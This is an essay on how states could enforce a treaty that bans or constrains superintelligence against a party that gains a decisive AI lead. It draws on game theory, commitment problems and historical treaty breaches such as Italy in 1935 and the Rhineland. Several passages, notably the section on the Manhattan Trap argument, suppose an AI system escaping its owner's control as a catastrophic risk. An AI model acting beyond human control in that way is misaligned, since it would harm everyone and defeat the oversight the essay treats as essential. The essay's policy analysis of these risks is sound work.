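# Enforcing a superintelligence treaty against a state with a decisive AI advantage

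## The problem of enforcing a treaty against its strongest party

A superintelligence treaty would be an agreement between states about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks. None exists yet. Some proposals would forbid states from building such a system. Others would allow it if the state holding it shares control or postpones the largest decisions. Either kind of treaty would be unusually hard to enforce, because superintelligence could make one party so strong that the others could no longer hurt it.

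Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, sign a treaty barring superintelligence. Together they own nearly all the world's AI chips, and each admits the others' inspectors to its data centres. After some years, researchers in A, working within the treaty's limits, find ways to get far more out of the same chips, and A pulls well ahead in research, industry and weapons design. Its government gives six months' notice of withdrawal, as the treaty allows, and promises to use whatever it builds for the good of all. A is now the *leader*, meaning the party that is ahead in AI and has left or broken the treaty, or may do so. B and C are the *remaining parties*, and they have at most six months to decide what to do.

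A's government could choose this course without being reckless. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to superintelligence, gives an example in which American officials are about to build one. They put the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if they hold back at 20 percent. They regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one. By those estimates, building is the safer choice for them, though it carries a 10 percent risk to human survival. To keep A in the treaty, B and C have to change this calculation, either by persuading A that neither of them will build a superintelligence, which lowers the second estimate, or by penalizing A for leaving.

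International law has no police force to impose such a penalty. The UN Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the two states most likely to lead in AI, the United States and China, are both permanent members. Treaty law itself only lets the other parties suspend their obligations towards a state that commits a serious breach. That can hurt a state that has fallen behind, but it is a weak penalty for A, because freeing B and C from a ban on superintelligence threatens A only if one of them could still catch up. A may not even have breached the treaty, if it withdrew under the treaty's own terms. Enforcement therefore depends on what B and C can do to A with their own means.

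### Four responses

**Sanctions** cut trade, investment and access to banks. They hurt A if it relies on foreign suppliers or buyers that it cannot soon replace. B and C must also be able to bear losing their sales to A and access to its products, which by then may include the best AI services on the market.

A **coalition** pools the strength of states that could do little alone. B and C might merge their AI programmes, or bring in neutral countries so that A cannot evade the sanctions by trading with them. The coalition needs enough combined strength to put pressure on A, and members who will refuse a separate deal even though A will have a lot to offer the first one that accepts.

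**Compute denial** means cutting a state off from AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote access to them. The United States already does this to China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. Denial can push a state to make its own chips, as President Trump said in remarks quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell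 them, they'll make them themselves." It can also provoke retaliation, and analysts who spoke to the broadcaster CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to respond to new restrictions with its own.

The United States is denying chips to a country that trails it in making them, whereas B and C would have to deny something to A, the strongest AI power in the world. To do that, they must control a step in the supply chain that A cannot reproduce, and A would still keep every chip it already has.

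**Force** ranges from covert sabotage and cyberattack to air strikes on data centres and nuclear threats. Katzke and Futerman think that a state in fear for its survival might try a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited too. For the threat to work, B and C must be able to find and reach their targets and survive A's reply. To survive a reply, nuclear states rely on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Finding the targets may be just as hard. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which states hold AI progress down by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. One of their main concerns is that this stays stable only while rivals can monitor those projects. Frontier training is hard to hide because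 it currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

All four responses also require A to believe that B and C would carry them out when the time came, which is different from B and C being able to do so.

### Decisive strategic advantage and three kinds of immunity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). A treaty party with such an advantage would prevail over all the others combined, even if they coordinated perfectly.

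Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for the military form of this advantage. The leap in capability must be very fast, because other states could keep up with a gradual one by building their own systems, or see it coming and interfere. The new system must also break nuclear deterrence. As long as a rival can credibly threaten to destroy a few of the leader's cities, the leader has reason to hold back, however good its AI is.

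Enforcement can fail well before A is able to dominate the world. Domination requires A to impose its will on B and C, but A can escape punishment just by stopping them from imposing theirs. This weaker condition is better described as immunity, and it can be economic, technological or military. A has economic immunity when it can do without foreign goods, markets and money, so that sanctions do it little harm. It has technological immunity when it can make its own chips and chipmaking machines, or already has enough computing power to finish building superintelligence, so that compute denial comes too late. It has military immunity when B and C can no longer do unacceptable damage to it by force, or would lose far more than A in trying.

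A might not become immune to economic pressure and military attack at the same time. A country with automated factories and plentiful energy could withstand an embargo while its data centres were still within range of B's missiles. Another might have impenetrable defences but still depend on imported machines to make its chips. B and C should therefore look for whichever weakness A still has at the time. If the only remaining weakness is military, however, the treaty survives only as long as B and C are prepared to threaten war with a nuclear power, and they may well prefer to abandon the treaty.

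Analysts disagree on whether any state will gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write about artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field), give several reasons for doubt. Progress may be continuous, so that a state would have to be many steps ahead of its rivals rather than one. Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a very clever system cannot produce overnight. Rivals can steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, on which only the top level would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. Rivals can also resort to sabotage or missile strikes. Finally, an advance fast enough to open a huge gap would also raise the risk that no human government controls the resulting AI. They do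 not call any of these reasons conclusive.

The question of enforcement is therefore what the other parties could still do if one of them did gain such a lead. The doubts about that happening give B and C only limited reassurance. Two of them, theft and sabotage, keep the gap small only if B and C act in time, and whether they would is still in question. The other doubts are mainly about domination, but A can be out of reach of punishment long before it can rule anyone.

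### Halt treaties and power-sharing treaties

The timing of a breach matters as much as the violator's strength, and the two families of treaty differ on timing.

A *halt treaty* forbids building superintelligence. Barnett and Scher favour one that would impose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, which they say could last decades, until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue without catastrophe. Miotti (2026) also publicly advocates a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

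Under a halt treaty, a state commits the breach before it gains the advantage. If A starts a forbidden training run in March and finishes the system the following January, B and C have ten months in which A is strong but still vulnerable. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about military attacks, which would have to come before the system exists, because if other states can still deter its owner afterwards, the advantage was never decisive. The length of this window depends on A's *breakout time*, the time a state needs to obtain what the treaty forbids once it openly breaks the treaty. Secret preparation shortens it, and so does progress in whatever the treaty still permits. In the opening case, A's lawful research had taken it most of the way before it gave notice. Katzke and Futerman expect that satellites and other intelligence would reveal the enormous data centres such a project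 needs, but they concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Both are likely over a halt of several decades.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a halt treaty would need much enforcement. They model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, both sides get 10 points if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, no one gains by cheating on a partner who complies, and inspection is enough to reassure both sides. The argument depends heavily on the low payoff for building alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, start from payoffs that believers in a race would accept, where building alone earns 4 and joint restraint 3. Their own objections lower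 the 4 to 3. They warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, but when the two options tie, a slightly more confident government has a reason to defect. The leader is the party most likely to feel confident, so self-enforcement is weakest in the case where B and C would most need it.

A *power-sharing treaty* allows superintelligence but binds its holder to share control or postpone major decisions. Suppose B and C agree to hold back their own programmes while A builds the system. In return, A promises that a joint council will direct it and that no one will use it to make irreversible decisions for twenty years. This may be easier to sign than a halt, since A gives up less, but it is much harder to enforce. B and C must keep their promises first, while A's main obligations begin only when the system works, which may also be when A becomes immune to enforcement.

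Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*: a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Inspection works in the trust dilemma because the other side can see the cheating and stop cooperating too. It does not solve the commitment problem, because B and C could watch A openly dissolve the joint council and have no effective way to respond. A public pledge would not add much either. Katzke and Futerman class public pledges as a relatively weak device and hold that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a state's survival. A ruined reputation would matter even less to a country that no longer needs anything from the others.

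This weakness also matters before the system exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate its rivals. Under a power-sharing treaty, B and C have their best chance of stopping A while A is still keeping every promise, when the treaty gives them no grounds to act. Drafters can reduce this problem by making some obligations due early, such as admitting foreign staff to the project or placing hardware on B's soil, but the most important promise still falls due last.

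### Existing agreements, November 2026

No binding treaty restricts superintelligence, and the term has become ambiguous because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary arrangement with American technology companies and places no duty on any foreign state. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is written as a binding treaty, but it needs five ratifications and by September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Its conference of parties would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Also in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China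 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. President Macron of France came closest to proposing a penalty when he argued, in a video message to the same summit, that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration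 that 18 heads of state and government have signed.

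## Theory: when a threat to punish is credible

A treaty that no outside authority enforces lasts only while each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists study this with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice year after year and can answer cheating in one year with punishment in the next. A party that cheats gains something at once and pays for it later. How much the later payments matter depends on *d*, the weight the party gives to next year compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as much as a loss of 9 today, and a loss of 10 in two years as much as 8.1. A yearly punishment that never ends therefore adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*) times its yearly size, and the party complies if

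gain from cheating ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × punishment per year.

Suppose A would gain 10 units by breaking the treaty, and B and C can reduce its payoff by 2 units a year in response. With *d* at 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so A would lose 18 units from the punishment. That is more than it would gain, so A complies.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) models a tariff treaty between two states that would otherwise both charge 100 percent. It assumes that each state values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot support a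 cut of more than about 37 percent. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, and that gain may be far more or far less than the harm it did to the others.

Many scholars of international law think this approach overrates punishment. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a "managerial school" whose members regard formal enforcement provisions as almost irrelevant. They find that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. They blame breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommend consultation, technical help and openness. Downs and colleagues accept the good record but doubt the conclusion. They compare it to the reasoning of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals, and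 decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments pick treaties they expect to keep, and most treaties ask for little that the parties would not have done anyway. Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would do without it. For a state on the verge of building superintelligence, a ban would be about as deep as a treaty can get, so the good record of shallower treaties should give B and C little reassurance.

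An AI lead makes compliance less attractive to A in three ways. First, it raises the gain from cheating, because the prize is larger and closer. If the gain goes from 10 to 40 while the punishment stays at 2 a year, A breaks the treaty. Second, it shrinks the punishment, as A learns to do without foreign goods and suppliers. At 1 a year the punishment is worth only 9, too little to deter A even if the gain is still 10. Third, it may end the repeated game by making A immune to punishment. B and C have to take 2 a year from A for eight years to outweigh a gain of 10. If A expects to be immune after two years, it counts only the punishment in those years, worth about 3.4, and breaks the treaty.

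Caring more about the future does not help in that situation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can rely on punishing the other later, because whoever is shot first will be dead.

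The compliance condition also assumes that B and C will carry out the punishment. Punishing A harms them too, and each would prefer that the other do it. If they punish A by abandoning the treaty, they lose whatever protection it still offered. A will therefore consider whether B and C, once a breach has happened, would be better off punishing it than ignoring it.

### The commitment problem

Fearon argues that because fighting destroys things, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to war. He finds two reasons why rational governments may fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, because each has reasons to bluff. Or they may agree on everything and still face a commitment problem, which he models with a state whose power is about to rise.

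A simplified version fits the treaty. Each year, A on one side and B and C on the other divide something worth 1 in total, such as markets, territory or control over AI. If the two sides fight, the winner decides the division from then on. A would win with probability *p* today, and with a higher probability *p′* from next year, once its new AI is working. Acting reduces what B and C receive by an amount *c* in every year from then on. A recurring loss is more realistic here than a one-off loss, because *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a one-off loss becomes negligible for states that care a great deal about the future.

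If B and C act now, they can expect 1 − *p* − *c* a year. If they wait, the best A can do for them is to hand over everything this year. It cannot bind itself for later years, when it will offer only what they could get by fighting then. That is 1 − *p′* − *c*, or nothing if fighting would leave them worse off than giving in. This year has a weight of 1 − *d* in the total and all later years together have a weight of *d*. Even if A concedes everything today, B and C therefore prefer to act now when

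1 − *p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, 1 − *p′* − *c*),

where max means the larger of the two numbers in the bracket.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and 0.95 next year, and *d* is again 0.9. B and C will act now if *c* is below 0.4, but once power has shifted, they will act only if *c* is below 0.05.

| Yearly cost of acting (*c*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Do they act now? | Do they act next year? |
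|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.13 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No | No |

With a cost of 0.20, A has good reason to fear B and C this year but not next year, even if their governments, weapons and anger stay the same, because power will have shifted toward A. B and C therefore have to act before they can see how A behaves with a working system, since by then they would accept almost anything rather than fight. Fearon adds that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If B and C could commit today to fighting next year, A could not exploit its new strength, and B and C would not need to fight now.

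If war would do B and C 0.45 of harm, their threat to fight is not credible, and A can ignore it from the start. They have an even chance of winning, but war would ruin them, so they do better to take what A offers this year and submit afterwards. B and C may therefore get more from threatening a weaker measure. If an embargo had only a 20 percent chance of stopping A but did them just 0.05 of harm, it would be worth 0.15 to them. That is more than the 0.10 they get by waiting, so A would have to take the threat seriously.

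A also can't do much to persuade B and C to wait by offering concessions now. Everything it could hand over this year is worth just 0.10 in the calculation, because the rest of the future weighs nine times as much. B and C want a guarantee about later years. A might be glad to give one, but Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both sides know it would be worth little. This problem can arise even if neither side is aggressive. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, rather than a later attack.

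Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have calmed them by promising not to press its interests in the Balkans too hard, but he thinks such a deal was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing, since a stronger Russia would have pressed them anyway. He claims that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

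Fearon does see a way out when the rising state can give away some of the sources of its strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that nobody had a reason to attack before the balance changed. A could similarly place part of its computing power under B's or C's control, provided it did so before it finished the system.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

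The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of preventive war, surprise attack and disputes over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts more within a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In his version of the preventive-war model, fighting destroys a share of the stakes. If both sides are very patient, a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95 leads to war when fighting would destroy less than about 31 percent of the stakes.

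A slower rise can have the opposite result. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year for nine years, from 0.5 to 0.95, and that acting reduces B and C's payoff by 0.20. In the first year, acting is worth 0.30 to them. Waiting can be worth up to 0.325, because A can make a generous offer now and they will still be fairly strong next year. Waiting remains the better choice every year, so they never act. A gives them three quarters of the benefits in the first year and half in the sixth. By the seventh, A's chance of winning is 0.8, so fighting is worth nothing to them and A can stop sharing the benefits. With these numbers, B and C would have acted in the first year only if they had expected A's chance to rise by more than about eight points over the next year.

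Powell reports a similar result from a later model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military power. The states never fight as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. Instead, one side keeps demanding a little more, and the other is always just willing to give it. War requires a sudden jump in power, such as when a state loses a mountain pass or a river line. Powell thinks this jump must be large if fighting does lasting damage. When fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, A's chance of winning must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

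This is a reason to worry about a gradual AI race. If B and C foresee a sudden leap to superintelligence, they have a strong reason to act before it happens. If A's lead widens a little every year, they never have one good moment to act, and A can reach immunity by making concessions to them along the way. Under a halt treaty, A might do this through a series of small breaches, each too minor to fight over.

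### Acting on suspicion

So far, we have assumed that B and C know the shift is coming, but in practice they would have to guess. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, and only a minority from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the government from making it, and peace prevails. If the government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

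How much evidence B and C need before acting depends on how much they would lose by acting. Suppose they currently receive half of the benefits. If A is complying, they will keep that half indefinitely, which is worth 0.50. If A is secretly building, they will get half this year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 0.05. If acting loses them 0.20, they end up with 0.30 either way, so they should act if they think A is more than 44 percent likely to be building. The threshold is 11 percent for a method that loses them only 0.05, such as covert sabotage, and 89 percent for one that loses them 0.40.

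Methods of punishment that demand little of B and C therefore stay credible for longer, but B and C are also more tempted to use them on a state that has done nothing wrong. This creates an *assurance problem*. A threat works only if B and C also make a believable promise to leave A alone when it complies. If A expects punishment either way, it has no reason to hold back and may even hurry to reach safety sooner.

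Once the compliance condition accounts for wrongful punishment, A complies if its gain from cheating is smaller than the punishment multiplied by the *difference* between its chance of being punished if it cheats and its chance of being punished if it complies. With the earlier gain of 10 and punishment of 18, if B and C punish cheating nine times out of ten and wrongly punish compliance one time in ten, the deterrent is worth 14.4 and A complies. If they wrongly punish compliance half the time, the deterrent falls to 7.2 and A cheats, so their greater readiness to punish has weakened the treaty.

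Good inspection raises the chance of catching a cheat and lowers the chance of punishing an innocent party. In the example with a cost of 0.20, B and C prefer to fight if A keeps building. If A visibly stops, its chance of winning stays at 0.5 and both sides gain from a settlement. Any division that gives B and C at least 0.30 a year is better for them than fighting.

However, transparency brings peace only if A can still choose whether the shift in power happens. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result depends on deterring an investment that a government has not yet made. In the opening case, A pulled ahead through lawful research, so B and C's inspectors might watch every step without finding anything the treaty forbids. The shift then resembles economic growth, and Powell's and Fearon's reasoning applies in full, so the two sides can agree exactly on what is coming and still fight over it.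 A treaty that limits only the last stage of building superintelligence is exposed to this danger in a way that a treaty covering research and computing power is not.

### Divided governments and unknown odds

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell instead splits a state into two factions, one of which holds power. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chances of staying in power, it may choose war even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. Powell finds this more likely when victory is probable, the losses from war are small and control of the state is very valuable.

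Superintelligence could make control of the state more valuable than ever. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own compatriots, which would make a successful coup far more likely. They offer this as a reason for the United States not to race, and it is one for most Americans, but it may attract the people who expect to be in charge. Penalties that hurt A's population can likewise fail if the people deciding whether to break the treaty do not feel them or expect that they will soon no longer answer to voters. Internal divisions can also weaken B's threats. Its government may refuse to impose an embargo that would serve the country because the companies that would lose most have influence over ministers.

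Nobody will know *p*, *p′* and *c* either. B and C want A to believe they would lose little by acting, whether or not that is true, so A learns nothing when they merely say so. Fearon shows that an announcement changes the other side's behaviour only if a less determined state would hesitate to make it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin had already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning. Governments can make their warnings more persuasive with steps that a less determined state would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their reputation at home. These steps also carry a real risk of starting the war they are meant to prevent.

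A has the reverse difficulty. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence on its opponent, but it could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining its plans, because that would have helped Russia defend itself. If A has AI-designed weapons that would defeat any attack, it may likewise be unable to prove this without showing B and C how to counter them. B and C could then go to war wrongly believing that they had an even chance of winning.

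Better information can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain, which was unsure through the 1930s what would satisfy Hitler and made one concession after another. By 1939 it had learned enough to conclude that he wanted more than it could ever accept. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to superintelligence. It concludes that bluffing and the commitment problem create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state finishes building a superintelligence, and that the commitment problem contributes more to that risk.

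### The Manhattan Trap argument

All of this assumes that A would control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman think that dropping this assumption nearly solves the enforcement problem. They argue that a government racing for a decisive military advantage would need a very fast leap in AI ability, which would leave researchers very little time to adapt their methods of control. Losing control of a machine able to defeat the world's armed forces would be catastrophic for its owner as well, so a government that believes such an advantage is possible should also take this danger seriously. They add that rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and conclude that once leaders understand this, the prospect of war may be enough to enforce a treaty.

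If Katzke and Futerman are right, the parties need only modest trust in one another. With the payoffs in their illustration, where building alone earns 2 and joint restraint earns 10, A prefers to hold back as long as it thinks B and C are more than 11 percent likely to do the same. This low threshold supports their claim that inspection can be far from perfect. But the threshold is very sensitive to the payoff for building alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, A needs to be more than 50 percent confident that B and C will hold back. If it rises above 10, A will build however much it trusts the others.

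Whether that payoff is 2 or 12 depends mostly on how safe A believes its own AI to be. Katzke and Futerman's example of American officials who build despite a 10 percent risk of losing control shows how the argument can fail. Those officials would hold back if inspectors convinced them that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was 5 percent rather than 20. More confident officials, who put the risk of losing control at 2 percent, would still build even at 5 percent. They might be wrong, but they would act on their own estimate, and a government that leads the field is likely to have advisers who trust their own safety work.

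Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) support this reply in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster, the countries are more likely to accelerate, and can end up in a race that both would rather have avoided. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. However, Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop the technology, so they do not test a halt treaty under which nobody does. They also assume that both countries see the same risks, so their model does not cover the case B and C have most reason to worry about, in which only the leader thinks its AI is safe.

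Another gap in the Manhattan Trap argument is that it covers only a sudden leap to military domination, and A can become immune to punishment without one. If A's lead widens slowly, A has more time to work on controlling its AI, and the danger is less closely tied to the size of the prize. Its rivals' threat to attack also becomes less credible, for the reasons that apply to any gradual shift.

Fear of an uncontrolled AI could still make the remaining parties' threat credible. In the worked example, they would not fight a war that cost 0.45, because submitting was better. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that A loses control of its system, and that B and C consider this as far below submission as submission is below getting everything they want. Waiting is then worth only 0.01, against 0.05 for acting, so the threat becomes credible. Katzke and Futerman, however, assume that a government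 concerned with survival considers being at an enemy's mercy as bad as extinction. On that view, B and C had already counted submission as the worst possible outcome, so the risk of A losing control gives them no further reason to fight.

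## Case histories: treaty breakers and the American nuclear monopoly

Inspectors can establish that a state has broken a treaty, but other governments then have to decide what to do about it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that his colleagues were neglecting this second step. In January 1961, when they were mostly debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?". Even near-certain detection, he argued, will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", a passage quoted by Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

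Iklé considered the possible responses to a violation in the article and in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and the injured states would be tempted to lift them once they wanted something else from the violator. Those states could also rebuild the forces they would have had without the treaty, but Iklé thought this "restorative measure" was a poor deterrent. Suppose an undetected breach is worth 10 to the violator, and a detected one leaves it no better or worse off. If inspectors catch nine breaches out of ten, a breach is still worth 1 on average.

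To deter cheating, the injured states have to leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. If the violator loses 5 when a breach is detected, cheating is worth −3.5 on average. Iklé wanted states to show in advance that they would respond to a violation by arming beyond the level they had given up, despite the expense and the risk of a faster arms race. This works only against a state they can outbuild, and A may no longer be one.

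Iklé's reasoning suggests four questions to ask about past breaches: which side was stronger, what the enforcers stood to lose by responding, how fast the violator moved, and what happened in the end.

### The League of Nations and Italy, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, whose Covenant obliged members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of it. The League voted its first sanctions on 11 October, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*, and the main economic ones began in November. Members stopped lending to Italy, stopped buying its goods, and stopped selling it arms and certain raw materials.

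League members went on selling Italy oil, coal, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton. The official reason was that Italy could buy these from countries outside the League, notably the United States. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* quotes Winston Churchill, who scorned the resulting list of banned exports. The list included aluminium, almost the only metal of which Italy had a surplus, and scrap iron and iron ore, which Italian industry hardly used. The League still allowed exports of the steel billets and pig iron that Italian industry needed.

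Oil was the most important omission from the sanctions. Using data from Italy's industrial census of 1937–38, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) estimates that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying it, but was vulnerable to an oil embargo that also covered oil residues. Much depended on whether the United States took part. A working-paper version, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, suggests that Britain and France could have persuaded Washington to join, but calls this a personal opinion. According to a February 1936 press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, League experts thought that if members withheld their tankers, Italy would have to rely on German, American and Japanese ones.

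Britain and France were much stronger than Italy, and the Royal Navy could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships. Sky History's *Ethiopia stands alone as Italy invades* notes that both governments feared that closing the canal or cutting off oil would start a war in Europe. France also wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. Their foreign ministries therefore looked for a compromise peace that would make an oil sanction unnecessary. *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* recounts that the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, went to Paris on 7 December to settle the terms with the French premier, Pierre Laval, and that the plan leaked to the French press almost at once. The plan would have given Italy much of Ethiopia, and the outcry forced Hoare to resign.

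In February 1936 the League's experts estimated that a universal oil embargo on Italy would take three to three and a half months to have its full effect. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May, less than three months later. An embargo in November 1935 might have stopped the invasion, but one adopted after that estimate would probably have come too late. Mussolini used the League's existing sanctions to rally Italians behind the war, blaming foreigners for the hardship. The League lifted the sanctions in July.

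The enforcers chose measures that Italy would not fight over, but Italy could also endure them. B and C could make the same mistake with A, for example by banning its consumer AI products while still selling it the machines it needs to make chips.

### The Rhineland, March 1936

While the League was still debating oil, Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of its territory bordering France and Belgium. The Treaty of Versailles had barred German forces from the area. Germany had accepted that treaty under duress in 1919, but it had willingly confirmed the ban at Locarno in 1925.

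About 20,000 German soldiers entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, and only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. France had a far larger army, but its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, told ministers he could not act without mobilising, which would have been expensive and unpopular a few weeks before an election. He also greatly overestimated the German force by counting police and party paramilitaries as soldiers. Britain did not want to fight over German troops on German soil, and Italy, which had guaranteed the Locarno agreement, was under sanctions from the same countries that now needed its help. On the day of the breach, Hitler offered his neighbours new non-aggression pacts. The League Council condemned Germany but imposed no penalty.

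Hitler reportedly said later that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. Some historians doubt that they would have left without a fight, but few think Germany could have won in 1936. Germany then fortified the border, which made it harder for France to threaten an invasion on behalf of Czechoslovakia or Poland. By the time Britain and France declared war in 1939, Germany was far stronger.

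Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland followed a long series of breaches. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) traces Germany's evasion of the Versailles arms limits from 1919 to 1935. The threat of occupation was the most effective sanction in the short run, though it may have deepened German resentment of the treaty. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcement. They had often disagreed about it in the 1920s, and in the 1930s they agreed more often, but usually to do nothing. Germany thus regained its strength in steps each too small to fight over, much as A could under a halt treaty.

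### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In both of these cases, governments had to agree on a punishment after the breach, but in 1946 the United States proposed agreeing on one beforehand. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, and it would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Inspection would be much easier because anyone else running such a plant would obviously be in breach.

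Baruch wanted penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating material for one and seizing one of the authority's plants. He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, and he wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to block them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission. His reason was what we have called breakout time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an existing plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He thought that left too little time for a long debate about punishment.

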